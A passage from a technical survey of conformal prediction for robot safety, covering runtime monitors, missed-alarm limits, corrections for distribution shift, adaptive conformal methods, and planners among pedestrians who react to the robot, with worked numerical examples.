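If δ = 0.05 and the monitor clears a fifth of all runs, up to 25 per cent of the cleared runs may fail. If the monitor clears only one run in twenty, the theorem allows all of them to fail. Lindemann and colleagues note in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, but an operator who sees the monitor clear a run is unlikely to have read the footnote.

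Rates close to this limit can arise in ordinary conditions. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 flights pass low over the ground, with a forecast margin of 5 metres, and 200 pass high, with a forecast margin of 40 metres. The forecasts are usually accurate to within a few metres, and C is 9 metres, so the monitor clears all the high flights and none of the low ones. But on 40 of the high flights, the aircraft meets a downdraught that the predictor has not learned to predict and drops 50 metres below its forecast height. Another 20 of the low flights also fail.

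| | In the example | Limit implied by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs that are cleared and fail | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 5% |
| Share of cleared runs that fail | 40 of 200 (20%) | 25% |
| Share of failing runs that were cleared | 40 of 60 (67%) | 83% |

More calibration runs would not change these figures, because C is already correct for flights as a whole.

One remedy is to calibrate by type. The monitor has already computed ρ̂ when it decides whether to clear a run, so "forecast margin above 30 metres" is a valid type. If C were calibrated on high flights alone, it would rise to about 50 metres, and the monitor would no longer clear them. Alternatively, the team can fix C and then measure the failure rate among cleared runs on fresh data. If 59 cleared runs contain no failures, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most 5 per cent, by the same calculation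 as for finished controllers. If the monitor clears a fifth of runs, getting 59 cleared runs takes about 295 new runs.

A similar misreading can arise when the user searches for the best δ. Lindemann and colleagues suggest trying many values to find the smallest one at which the run still passes. The result is

(1 + number of calibration scores of at least ρ̂) / (K + 1).

If three of 199 calibration scores are at least as large as ρ̂, this gives 4/200, or 2 per cent. This is a p-value, not the chance that this run will fail. For any limit fixed in advance, the chance that a run both gets a value at or below the limit and fails is at most that limit. In the flight example, every high flight would get a value of about 4 per cent, although a fifth of them fail.

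A run that the monitor does not clear isn't necessarily in danger; most of the low flights, for example, land safely. To predict failures as well, the monitor needs a second bound C′, calibrated on the opposite score ρ − ρ̂. If ρ̂ < −C′, the run would fail even if the forecast were too pessimistic by C′. Giving each bound half of δ keeps the total probability of a wrong verdict below δ.

### Checking more than once

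The guarantee holds for one check at a time t chosen in advance, but a real monitor checks repeatedly, and each check is another chance to wrongly clear a run that will fail. Suppose 30 per cent of runs will fail, and at each check the forecast wrongly predicts that one in seven of these will be safe, independently of earlier checks. A single check then wrongly clears 4.3 per cent of all runs, which is within the limit for δ = 0.05. Over ten checks, the monitor wrongly clears about 24 per cent of all runs at least once.

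Dividing δ by the number of checks restores the guarantee. Ten checks at δ = 0.05 then need at least 199 calibration runs. As with prediction errors, it is usually better to give each run one score that covers all the checks:

R = max over the check times t of α_t (ρ̂_t − ρ),

where ρ̂_t is the forecast robustness at time t and the positive weights α_t are fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds ρ ≥ ρ̂_t − C/α_t then hold at all check times together. The monitor may stop at any of them, or choose the most favourable.

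Suppose three checks forecast margins of 14, 25 and 18 metres, and C/α_t is 20, 12 and 8 metres at those checks. Subtracting gives lower bounds of −6, 13 and 10 metres. The monitor clears the run at the second check, and the bound of 13 metres stays valid after the third because all three bounds hold simultaneously.

For a rolling requirement, such as staying above 750 metres for the next two seconds, ρ also changes with t. The same score works if it compares each forecast with the outcome for its own window. Calibration recordings must then continue for two seconds after the last check.

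Some monitors start only when a trigger occurs, such as the aircraft first falling below 800 metres. The time of the check then varies from run to run, but the guarantee still holds if the engineer applies the same trigger to the calibration runs and scores each at its own trigger time. Calibration runs that never set off the trigger drop out, so at least 19 must set it off for δ = 0.05.

### Limiting missed alarms

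If only 4 per cent of runs fail, a monitor that clears every run satisfies P(cleared and fails) ≤ 0.05 while missing every failure. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, therefore limit the share of unsafe situations that pass without a warning:

P(alarm, given that the run is unsafe) ≥ 1 − δ.

The method calibrates on unsafe runs alone. Let M be the number of unsafe calibration runs, and sort their forecast margins ρ̂ in increasing order. The alarm threshold is the margin with rank ⌈(M+1)(1−δ)⌉, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new forecast margin is at or below it. If a new unsafe run is exchangeable with the unsafe calibration runs, the usual rank argument shows that the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1−δ.

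With M = 19 and δ = 0.05, the monitor stays silent only if the forecast is better than every forecast given to an unsafe run. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 unsafe runs in practice. They also prove that with too few unsafe runs, any rule based only on the ranking of forecasts must raise false alarms in at least a fraction 1 − (M+1)δ of safe runs, which is 45 per cent for M = 10 and δ = 0.05.

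The calculation uses only unsafe runs, so a team can collect unsafe situations deliberately without correcting for how often they occur. The collected situations must still resemble the unsafe ones met in deployment, and their outcomes must be those that would occur without a warning. If a safety driver brakes in time, the recording no longer shows whether the run would have been unsafe.

Luo and colleagues tested a driver warning system on nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Because vehicles in the same scene influence each other, the researchers drew one trajectory at random from each scene. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the system kept the rate of missed alarms within its theoretical limit and raised false alarms in well under 1 per cent of safe cases.

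A system that predicts whether a robot arm will drop an object did less well. At δ = 0.05, it missed 5 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 11 per cent of successful grasps. If 2 per cent of grasps failed, 10,000 attempts would produce 190 correct alarms and 1,078 false ones. When the researchers replaced the forecast with random numbers, the rate of missed alarms stayed within its limit, but the system raised false alarms in at least 90 per cent of successful grasps.

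The limit on missed alarms is again marginal, so misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to the owner of a large fleet. They report that the miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of their data, and take this as evidence that failures are not strongly correlated. But they used one trajectory per scene and shuffled the data randomly, so the test could not have revealed misses that cluster within a scene.

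They also compare their method with a stronger guarantee, one that holds with high confidence for the specific calibration set used. They estimate that this would need a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/δ², or about 600 by their formula for δ = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence. The exact binomial correction needs only 59, so a fleet owner can get the stronger guarantee with about twice the recommended data, provided that the examples are independent.

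### Monitors trained for one requirement

The monitors of Lindemann and colleagues forecast states and derive the robustness, ρ, from them. In *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025) predict ρ directly from the current state. They choose one STL requirement, simulate many runs from many starting states, and train a neural network to predict the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of ρ. Calibration then widens or narrows all the predicted intervals by the same constant. The monitor labels a state safe if its interval lies entirely above zero, unsafe if it lies entirely below, and uncertain if it contains zero.

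The interval adapts to the state, so it can be narrower where the future is more predictable. Evaluating the small network takes microseconds, but each new requirement needs new labels and retraining, which took between 30 minutes and six hours in the experiments.

Because average coverage can again hide the failures, Cairoli and colleagues also calibrate separately on satisfying and violating runs and return the union of the two intervals. This produces more uncertain verdicts, as these results for δ = 0.1 show.

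| Share of test states | Wrongly judged safe, one calibration | Uncertain, one calibration | Wrongly judged safe, separate calibration | Uncertain, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated anaesthesia | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Second of four heated rooms | 3.75% | 0.25% | 0% | 27.25% |
| Three moving agents, margin in distance | 4% | 27% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Three moving agents, margin in time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

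In the last row, ρ is the number of time steps left before the verdict would change, which shows how soon an operator has to act. Violations were so rare in these data that their calibrated interval had to be very wide. That interval then appeared in the result for every state, which made the monitor useless.

The paper also tries to make coverage hold in each state by giving weight only to calibration states near the current one. This cut wrong "safe" verdicts from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent for anaesthesia, but raised them from 4 to 5.5 per cent for the agents whose margins are measured as distances.

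The paper calculates that coverage for its smaller systems should lie between 89.6 and 90.3 per cent. This range is too narrow because the calculation treats the 50 simulations from each starting state as independent data points, although simulations that share a start provide less information than independent ones. Measured coverage for single requirements ranged from 89.3 to 91.6 per cent, but some of this spread comes from the limited number of test states.

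For "φ and ψ", Cairoli and colleagues also propose the union of the two intervals. They state that it keeps the original 90 per cent coverage, but coverage can fall to 80 per cent. This happens if each requirement's robustness falls below both intervals in 10 per cent of runs and these are different runs for φ and ψ, because the robustness of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values. The union covered more than 90 per cent in the experiments, but the safe choice is their alternative method. It takes the smaller of the two predicted quantiles at each end and calibrates again on the combined requirement.

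Cairoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover checks at successive steps of one run, because the states at those steps are not exchangeable with independently drawn ones. When they applied the monitors to runs of 20 steps, the intervals followed the true robustness well but were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide.

### Checking a plan before the robot follows it

Some self-driving systems use one large neural network that turns camera images directly into a motion plan. There are no intermediate results to inspect, so a monitor has to check the plan itself. *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set Estimators* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the plan with the places other road users could reach.

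Their checker uses a trajectory predictor that allows for several possible futures, such as a car going straight or turning. From the predicted distributions, it computes a set of reachable positions for each road user by solving a convex optimisation problem. Conformal prediction then adjusts the sets so that they contain the true trajectories with high probability, and the checker rejects any plan that crosses one of them. If the other road users don't react to the robot, their trajectories don't depend on its plan, so the checker can test any number of candidate plans against the same sets.

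Large prediction sets help detect unsafe plans but also cause many safe ones to be rejected, especially when the predictor is unreliable. Chakraborty and colleagues add a Bayesian filter that resizes the sets during the drive based on how well the predictor has performed so far. On nuScenes, the method rejected fewer safe plans while still detecting the unsafe ones. A set that shrinks after a few good predictions may be too small when the other driver does something new, so the calibrated coverage extends to the resized sets only if the filter also runs on the calibration trajectories.

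## Correcting for conditions that differ from the calibration runs

The planners, certificates and monitors described so far assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Deployment often breaks this assumption, a problem called distribution shift. A team may calibrate in a simulator and then deploy the robot in a real square, record in summer and operate in winter, or move the robot to a city where people cross streets differently. The remedies below address shifts with outside causes, not shifts caused by people reacting to the robot. They differ mainly in what the engineer has to know about the shift.

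### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust conformal prediction, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires a limit ε on how far the deployment distribution can be from the calibration distribution. The resulting bound holds for every distribution within ε of the calibration distribution.

The simplest measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If winter runs are within 0.03 of summer runs, an event with a probability of 98 per cent in summer has a probability of at least 95 per cent in winter. An engineer who wants 95 per cent coverage in winter can therefore calibrate for 98 per cent in summer. In general, the bound is the p-th smallest calibration score, where

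p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

This is ordinary split conformal prediction with δ − ε in place of δ. At δ = 0.05, the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 49 for ε = 0.03 and to 99 for ε = 0.04. Once ε reaches δ, the bound is infinite for any number of calibration runs, because under the assumption a share δ of the deployment runs can then have arbitrarily large errors.

The method also works with other measures of distance, called f-divergences. A convex function f with f(1) = 0 defines each of them. Let g(β) be the smallest probability that an event can have in deployment if its probability in calibration is β. This is the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which

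β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ε.

The engineer finds the level β at which g(β) = 1 − δ and takes the score with rank ⌈(K+1)β⌉. For total variation, f(z) = |z − 1|/2, and the condition reduces to |z − β| ≤ ε, so the required level β is 1 − δ + ε, as before.

A limit ε on the shift between whole runs also applies to their scores, because computing a score from a run can't increase the distance between two distributions. But if a monitor uses the union bound and divides δ equally among H future steps, ε has to be smaller than δ/H, which is less than 0.003 for δ = 0.2 and H = 70. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* therefore uses the largest weighted error of each run as its score, so ε only has to be smaller than δ.

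### An aircraft with slightly different starting states

In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues test the correction on a simulated F-16. For 150 steps, or five seconds, the aircraft must stay at or above 100 feet and fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. A monitor forecasts the robustness ρ at step 80. On average, the calibration flights start at 1,000 feet and 650 feet per second, and the test flights start at 998 feet and 651 feet per second. The standard deviations are 10 feet and 5 feet per second, so each average shifts by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

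Lindemann and colleagues estimated the total variation distance at 0.129 and set δ = 0.2, so the correction raises the level from 80 to 92.9 per cent. With 700 calibration runs, the bound moves from the 561st smallest score to the 652nd. They repeated the experiment 500 times with 200 test flights each. The direct algorithm, which calibrates the error in the predicted robustness, fell short of 80 per cent coverage without the correction and exceeded it with the correction. The indirect algorithm, which starts from regions for the predicted states, was conservative enough to exceed 80 per cent even without the correction, but this is not guaranteed under other shifts.

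Both distributions of starting states are normal and known, so we can calculate the exact distance between them, which is 0.112. Even this small shift would rule out a finite bound at δ = 0.1. The cause is the choice of total variation, which permits the worst possible change in a share ε of the runs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another f-divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities, so it heavily penalises a deployment distribution that makes rare calibration runs common. For these starting states it is 0.04, and the required levels are much lower:

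| Quantile level | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Total variation, ε = 0.129 | 92.9% | no finite bound | no finite bound |
| KL divergence, ε = 0.04 | 89.6% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The KL divergence also has a weakness, since it is infinite if deployment includes situations that never occur in calibration. A second study in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* shows that a small shift can cause this. A simulated robot arm picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. In calibration, the box starts at a random point in a square with 20-centimetre sides, and in the test the square moves by one centimetre along both axes. Some test positions then lie outside the original square, so the KL divergence between the starting positions is infinite, while the total variation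 distance is just under 0.1.

The arm study used 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, and the corrected indirect bounds exceeded 80 per cent coverage. The study excluded runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so the guarantee covers only successful placements. A monitor can't determine in advance whether a placement will succeed.

### Measuring the shift on scores

The distributions of whole runs can differ much more than the distributions of their scores. In another F-16 example, each recorded altitude contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. This small difference accumulates over the 106 steps of a run, giving a total variation distance of about 0.74 between the distributions of runs. With a shift that large, no finite bound is possible at δ = 0.2. The scores depend on a forecast of only five steps, and the estimated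 distance between their distributions is 0.142, so the level rises to 94.2 per cent.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* reports 50 repetitions of this example, each with 2,000 calibration and 100 test runs. The direct algorithm reached 80 per cent coverage only with the correction. The paper also compares two indirect algorithms. One calibrates the errors in the predicted states, and the other calibrates how far each predicate function h falls below its forecast. The second was less cautious because it does not count harmless errors, where h is above its forecast. Its coverage was lower but still met the target.

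The paper extends both algorithms to swarms of drones. The requirements can refer to connections between drones, for example that each drone is always within two communication links of another drone above a given height. Each run of the whole swarm counts as one data point, so the same ε covers all the drones together. In the simulated case study, the drones fly among 14 obstacles at a reference speed of 6 in calibration and 5.9 in deployment.

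### Where ε comes from

These experiments used 800 to 1,000 runs from each distribution, including the deployment distribution, to estimate ε. An engineer who has 800 deployment runs can calibrate on them directly and needs no ε. According to both monitoring papers, the estimates were meant to validate the theory, and in practice ε is a tuning parameter, much like the safety factors in robust control.

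A small deployment sample doesn't solve the problem, because with 20 runs a single run changes an observed frequency by five percentage points, as much as δ = 0.05. It is usually better to test the bound itself on 59 deployment runs, as for a finished controller, which avoids measuring any distance between distributions.

Sometimes the system's design limits how far the distribution of runs can shift. If only the starting states change, as in the first F-16 study, the distribution of runs shifts no further than the distribution of starting states. This doesn't hold between simulation and reality, where the dynamics, sensor noise and pedestrians' behaviour may all differ. A team that has deployed similar robots elsewhere could measure how far those sites were from the simulator and choose a larger ε for the next site, but that site may still differ from the simulator more than all the earlier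 ones did.

Total variation also describes some simulator errors poorly. Suppose prediction errors are between 10 and 11 centimetres in the simulator and between 11 and 12 centimetres in reality. The total variation distance is then 1, the largest possible, even though adding one centimetre to the bound would restore the coverage. The survey mentions a version of robust conformal prediction based on the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, which allows all scores to move slightly and a small share to change arbitrarily. This metric suits a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere better than total variation does.

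### Reweighting when the change is known

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment. This method, which Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, assumes that the shift affects only some observable input u, such as the weather or the starting state. Given u, the scores must have the same distribution as before. Each calibration run gets the weight

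w(u) = density of u in deployment / density of u in calibration.

The method weights the new run by the same formula and assigns it an infinite score. The bound C is the smallest score for which the runs scoring at most C have at least a fraction 1 − δ of the total weight. The survey's summary of the method inverts the ratio and multiplies the scores by the weights, so following it would give the wrong bound and lose the guarantee.

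Suppose that 20 of 200 calibration runs took place in rain and had the 20 largest errors, and that rain will be four times as common in deployment. Each rainy run then has a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each dry run has a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

| δ = 0.05 | No correction | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for a new run in rain | tenth-largest error | second-largest error |
| Failure rate in rain | 48% | 10% |
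| Failure rate over all deployment runs | 19% | 4% |

The correction keeps the overall failure rate below 5 per cent, but the rate in rain is still higher because the guarantee averages over the weather. The correction also reduces the effective sample size. A common formula for this size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 100, so the 200 runs carry about as much information as 100 runs recorded in deployment conditions.

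Reweighting would have suited the first F-16 study well, because the only change was in the starting states, whose distributions were known. By the same formula, the 700 runs would have been equivalent to about 646, and reweighting would have given a finite bound at δ = 0.05. Robust conformal prediction is much more conservative in this case because it doesn't use the direction of the change.

Reweighting the calibration runs can't show how pedestrians move in snow if none of the runs took place in snow. It also fails if people behave differently under the same conditions, for example if people in the new city run in the rain while people in the old one put up umbrellas. If u is a camera image rather than a weather label, the engineer has to estimate the density ratio, and a handful of runs may end up with most of the weight.

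### Adjusting the level during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, the online method that widens the bands for erratic pedestrians, doesn't require a description of how conditions differ from the calibration runs. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 for data that arrive one at a time, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit et al., 2022) applied it to robot planning. It updates from each time step of the current run instead of treating a whole run as one data point.

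At step t, the method computes a bound from past errors at the level 1 − δ_t. It then observes whether the true position was outside its region (e_t = 1) or inside (e_t = 0), and updates

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where γ > 0 is a step size. With δ = γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0475 and a success raises it by 0.0025. If δ_t falls to zero or below, the region is the whole space, and if it reaches one, the region is empty.

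The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps. Write m for the share of steps with a miss and δ_1 for the starting value. Then

m − δ = (δ_1 − δ_{T+1}) / (γT).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, because δ_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ: no miss can occur when the region is the whole space, and a miss is certain when it is empty. The usual form of the bound is

|m − δ| ≤ (max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + γ) / (γT).

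The bound is loose for a single run. With δ = δ_1 = γ = 0.05 and 60 steps, its right-hand side is 1/3, so it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 38 per cent.

Most of this slack concerns runs with too few misses, which are harmless. Excess misses push δ_t down, and it can't go far below zero, so a closer calculation gives at most four misses in the 60 steps. But the method achieves this by producing regions that rule nothing out. After two misses at the start, δ_t is −0.045 and the region is the whole space for the next 19 steps, so a planner that has to avoid the region has no solution.

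With smaller step sizes, this limit disappears too. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.0008 and the last 30 errors as calibration data. With that step size, the guarantee would hold even with a miss at every one of 60 steps. δ_t is 0.0495, which makes the bound the largest of the 30 errors, and it would take 376 successes in a row before the method moved to the second-largest. In practice, such a planner adapts almost entirely because old errors drop out of the window, which the update rule does not require and its guarantee does not cover.

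Planning several steps ahead creates another difficulty, because the error of a three-step prediction is unknown until three steps later. Dixit and colleagues therefore use time-lagged scores. At each step, they compare the pedestrian's current position with the position predicted three steps earlier. Each prediction horizon has its own δ_t and radius. In Sheng and colleagues' example, the radii are 0.736 for one step ahead and 1.329 for two.

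Sheng and colleagues use these regions in a planner for robots whose own position is uncertain. A "shield" removes any action that could bring the robot too close to a predicted region within the planning horizon. They tested the planner on the recorded movements of up to hundreds of pedestrians and report that it maintained the intended level of safety.

### Why a low average miss rate does not make a run safe

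The safety target of Sheng and colleagues is itself a long-run average, under which the robot should keep its distance with a probability of at least 1 − δ per step. With δ = 0.05 and runs of 60 steps, this target permits an average of three unsafe steps per run, whereas the guarantees for whole runs allow any unsafe step in at most 5 per cent of runs.

The average miss rate also doesn't show when the misses occur. Suppose a robot is alone for 57 of its 60 steps and passes a pedestrian during the other three. If the predictions fail only during those three steps, the miss rate is 5 per cent, but the robot was unprotected whenever it was near someone. Uninformative regions can also meet the long-run guarantee. A method that returned the whole space at 19 out of every 20 steps and an empty region at the other would have the same miss rate.

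A miss does not always cause a collision, since the pedestrian may have moved away from the robot or the robot may be far away. Adaptive regions can therefore be useful in practice, especially when conditions drift slowly and the robot can observe many small errors before a large one matters. They are least useful when conditions change suddenly, because the first large error comes before any adjustment.

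### Using the severity and direction of errors

The standard update treats a miss of one centimetre like a miss of two metres. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness" and replace e_t in the update with

L_t = e_t(1 + βc_t).

Here c_t is the penalty for violating the safety constraint, scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method reacts to it. The penalty is zero if the prediction fails but the system stays safe.

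With δ = γ = 0.05 and β = 4, a harmless miss again lowers δ_t by 0.0475, which takes 19 successes to recover. The worst possible violation lowers it by 0.2475, which takes 99 successes. The long-run average of L_t equals δ. If the planner always finds a solution, violations can occur only at misses, so the average cost is at most δ/(1 + β), which is 0.01 here, compared with a limit of 0.05 under the standard rule.

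Wu and colleagues tested the rule in controllers that learn an unknown system while operating it. They report that it led to fewer violations and lower average violation costs than the standard rule in all their experiments. The stronger reaction still comes only after the first severe violation, so the method suits systems that can survive one. A larger β also pushes δ_t further below zero. While δ_t is negative, the safety margin equals the largest error considered possible, and the planner may find no control input that satisfies it.

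The direction of an error matters too. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combine the adaptive update with a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states. Their controller requires

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ)h(x_t),

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction κ per step. With κ = 0.3, a robot two metres from danger must still be at least 1.4 metres away after the next step.

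Noise in the motion makes the left-hand side uncertain, and only values below the forecast are dangerous. Suppose the true value is usually between 0.1 metres below the forecast and 0.5 metres above it. A symmetric interval would need a half-width of 0.5 metres, so the robot would have to plan for 1.9 metres instead of 1.4. An interval with separate lower and upper quantiles needs a margin of only 0.1 metres, and its width can vary with the state.

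The paper's formula trains these quantiles on the absolute error, which discards the sign. An engineer would have to use the signed error to get the smaller margin in this example. The paper also claims a safety probability of 1 − δ at each step, but the adaptive update guarantees that probability only as a long-run average.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes and falling back

A robot can also stop relying on its predictor when a scene looks unfamiliar. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* trains several small neural networks to predict the same pedestrian's motion. If they roughly agree, the car plans around their average prediction. If they disagree strongly, the car switches to a fallback controller that avoids every position the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

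The fallback needs no calibration data, but it is very cautious. A pedestrian who can run at three metres per second may be anywhere within six metres after two seconds, which is enough to block an ordinary street. Using the fallback all the time would often leave the car standing still, so the alarm threshold matters. The method measures disagreement as the variance of the predictions in the direction where they differ most, and sets the threshold to a conformal bound on this variance.

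In familiar conditions, the probability of a false alarm, which makes the car switch unnecessarily, is guaranteed to be at most δ per check. For a target of 4 per cent, the measured rate was 4.4 per cent, within the range expected for a finite calibration set. But if alarms were independent, a 4 per cent rate per check would cause at least one unnecessary switch in 56 per cent of runs with 20 checks. Using the largest disagreement in each run as the score would limit false alarms over the whole run.

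The calibration also departs from the rule of splitting data by whole runs. The calibration set contains one random time step from each trajectory, and the training set contains the rest. Because the networks were trained on the same pedestrians used for calibration, their predictions will probably agree more for those pedestrians than for a new one. This would make the threshold too low and increase false alarms, which waste time but don't reduce safety.

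The guarantee does not limit missed detections. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction, and the car then continues as if it were correct. In the tests, the researchers altered recorded trajectories so that the pedestrian ran straight at the car. The detector reliably recognised this behaviour, and the car never hit a pedestrian and reached its goal in most tests. The planner was safer in these scenes than that of Lindemann and colleagues, which has no detector, and more efficient in ordinary scenes than a planner that always avoids calibrated reachable sets.

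Running at a car is an extreme change, and subtler changes may be harder to detect. An engineer could collect unfamiliar runs and choose the threshold so that the detector misses at most a share δ of them, as Luo and colleagues do for unsafe situations. That limit would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar behaviour that were collected.

The alarm also has to come early enough. If a car needs ten metres to stop and the alarm comes when it is eight metres from a pedestrian, the fallback controller cannot stop safely in a straight line. The normal planner would therefore have to keep a safe fallback manoeuvre available at every step, even while the predictions look reliable, which loses some of the speed that the predictor was meant to provide.

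## When other agents react to the robot

Pedestrians and drivers slow down, step aside or speed up when a robot approaches, but the planners described earlier assume they don't react to it. The prediction regions determine how close the robot comes to people, its path changes how they move, and their changed movement produces errors unlike those in the calibration runs used to set the regions. The safety proof for planning among other agents then no longer applies, because it requires prediction errors that do not depend on the plan.

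### A bolder planner among pedestrians who swerve

Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a robot that always stays three metres away. The prediction error is at most 0.3 metres in 80 per cent of encounters and at most 0.5 metres in 95 per cent, so C = 0.5 metres for δ = 0.05. The engineers then install a planner that passes as close as its constraint allows, which is 0.5 metres plus C, or one metre, from the predicted position.

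Suppose also that pedestrians swerve when the robot comes within three metres, by 10 centimetres for each metre closer than that. At one metre they swerve 20 centimetres, which adds to the error the predictor would have made anyway. The total stays within 0.5 metres only if the original error was at most 0.3 metres, so coverage falls from 95 to 80 per cent. More runs with the cautious robot would not reveal this drop.

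The lost coverage is dangerous only if the pedestrian ends up closer to the robot than predicted, for example after stepping aside in the direction the robot has chosen.

### When the effect is small enough to ignore

Ignoring the reaction is defensible if the margin covers it. In the example, adding 20 centimetres to C restores the guarantee, provided nobody swerves by more than that. Ignoring the reaction is also defensible if the calibration runs come from a robot that behaves almost like the new one, or if the robot is so slow or unobtrusive that people hardly change course.

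In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulate one drone flying among five others. They compared four calibration rules, two of which kept a fixed radius of about 1.31 metres, and none led to a collision. They attribute this to the other drones having learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so that a change in one drone's plan had little effect on them.

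A test has to involve people who can react, because recorded pedestrians walk the same way whatever the robot does. A coin toss before each encounter can decide whether the robot uses the old planner or the new one, so that time of day and weather affect both groups alike. In the example, 100 encounters per planner would produce about 5 errors above C with the cautious planner and 20 with the bold one. If the planner made no difference, a result favouring the cautious planner this strongly would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 400 tests. A negative result doesn't apply to a planner that is bolder still.

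### Allowing for a limited reaction

A shift with total variation distance ε can lower coverage by at most ε. Coverage in the example falls by 15 percentage points, so ε must be at least 0.15. The KL divergence also limits the drop, because the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower coverage by at most 10 percentage points.

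The robust quantile from the previous section can compensate for such a loss, but here ε depends on the plan. A planner that looks for short paths tends to pass close to people, where they react most. A single ε has to be large enough for whichever plan the robot may choose that people would react to most, which makes the regions too large for all the others.

Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, estimates the shift while the robot drives. The planner compares each nearby car's position with earlier predictions. If the error exceeds a threshold, the planner assumes that the car is reacting and that its errors have grown from R to

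R / (1 − γ exp(−d²/(2h²))),

where d is the distance between the cars, γ = 0.2 and h = 8 metres. Errors are then 25 per cent larger at distance zero and 14 per cent larger at eight metres. The planner applies this formula to a sample of calibration scores, estimates the KL divergence between the original and enlarged scores, and computes a robust bound for every distribution within that divergence.

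The threshold is a "Huber quantile", which uses a quadratic penalty for small distances where an ordinary quantile uses a linear one. Prashar tuned it to flag roughly the expected share of cases. On unaltered recordings with δ = 0.2, it flagged 21 per cent, and the ordinary quantile flagged 17 per cent.

The formula for the enlarged errors is the weak point, because it is a heuristic and not a measurement of how drivers react. If the formula were exact, multiplying the radius by the same factor would restore coverage without any divergence estimate. If it understates the reaction, the estimated divergence may also be too small.

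Prashar tested the planner in a traffic simulator with learned driver models, starting from 100 recorded scenes. The target coverage was 80 per cent.

| Planner | Coverage | Time in collision or off the road | Average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores interaction | 70% | 22% | 0.27 m |
| Estimates the shift, ordinary threshold | 78% | 19.3% | 0.39 m |
| Estimates the shift, Huber threshold | 77% | 16% | 0.39 m |
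| Always assumes a large shift | 93% | 24% | 0.43 m |

Estimating the shift recovered most of the lost coverage, but coverage stayed below the target. The planner with the highest coverage spent the most time in collision or off the road, because its large regions often left it no path between other cars. The experiment also changed the other cars' speeds by up to 20 per cent and added new cars every four seconds, so it does not show how much of the original loss came from other cars reacting to the robot.

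### Recalibrating until the regions settle

Engineers can avoid modelling the reaction by repeatedly running the planner, calibrating on the resulting runs and updating the planner. In the swerving example, the runs at one metre give C = 0.7 metres. The updated planner then passes at 1.2 metres, pedestrians swerve by 18 centimetres, and the next calibration gives C = 0.68 metres. Each change in C is a tenth of the one before, and C settles at about 0.682 metres.

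The process can also fail to settle. If pedestrians swerved by 1.2 metres for each metre closer the robot came, a planner using C = 0.5 metres would need C = 2.9 metres. With that margin it would stay 3.4 metres away, nobody would swerve, and the next calibration would give 0.5 metres again. C would alternate between the two values forever. Averaging the old and new values at each step damps the oscillation. C then goes from 0.5 to 1.7, 1.58 and 1.59 metres, where the margin matches the behaviour it causes.

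Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use this kind of smoothing. They prove that the unsmoothed process converges if the product of two constants is below one. One constant limits how far the runs move when the margin changes, and the other limits how far the calibrated margin moves when the runs change. They measure the change in the runs by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the runs have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

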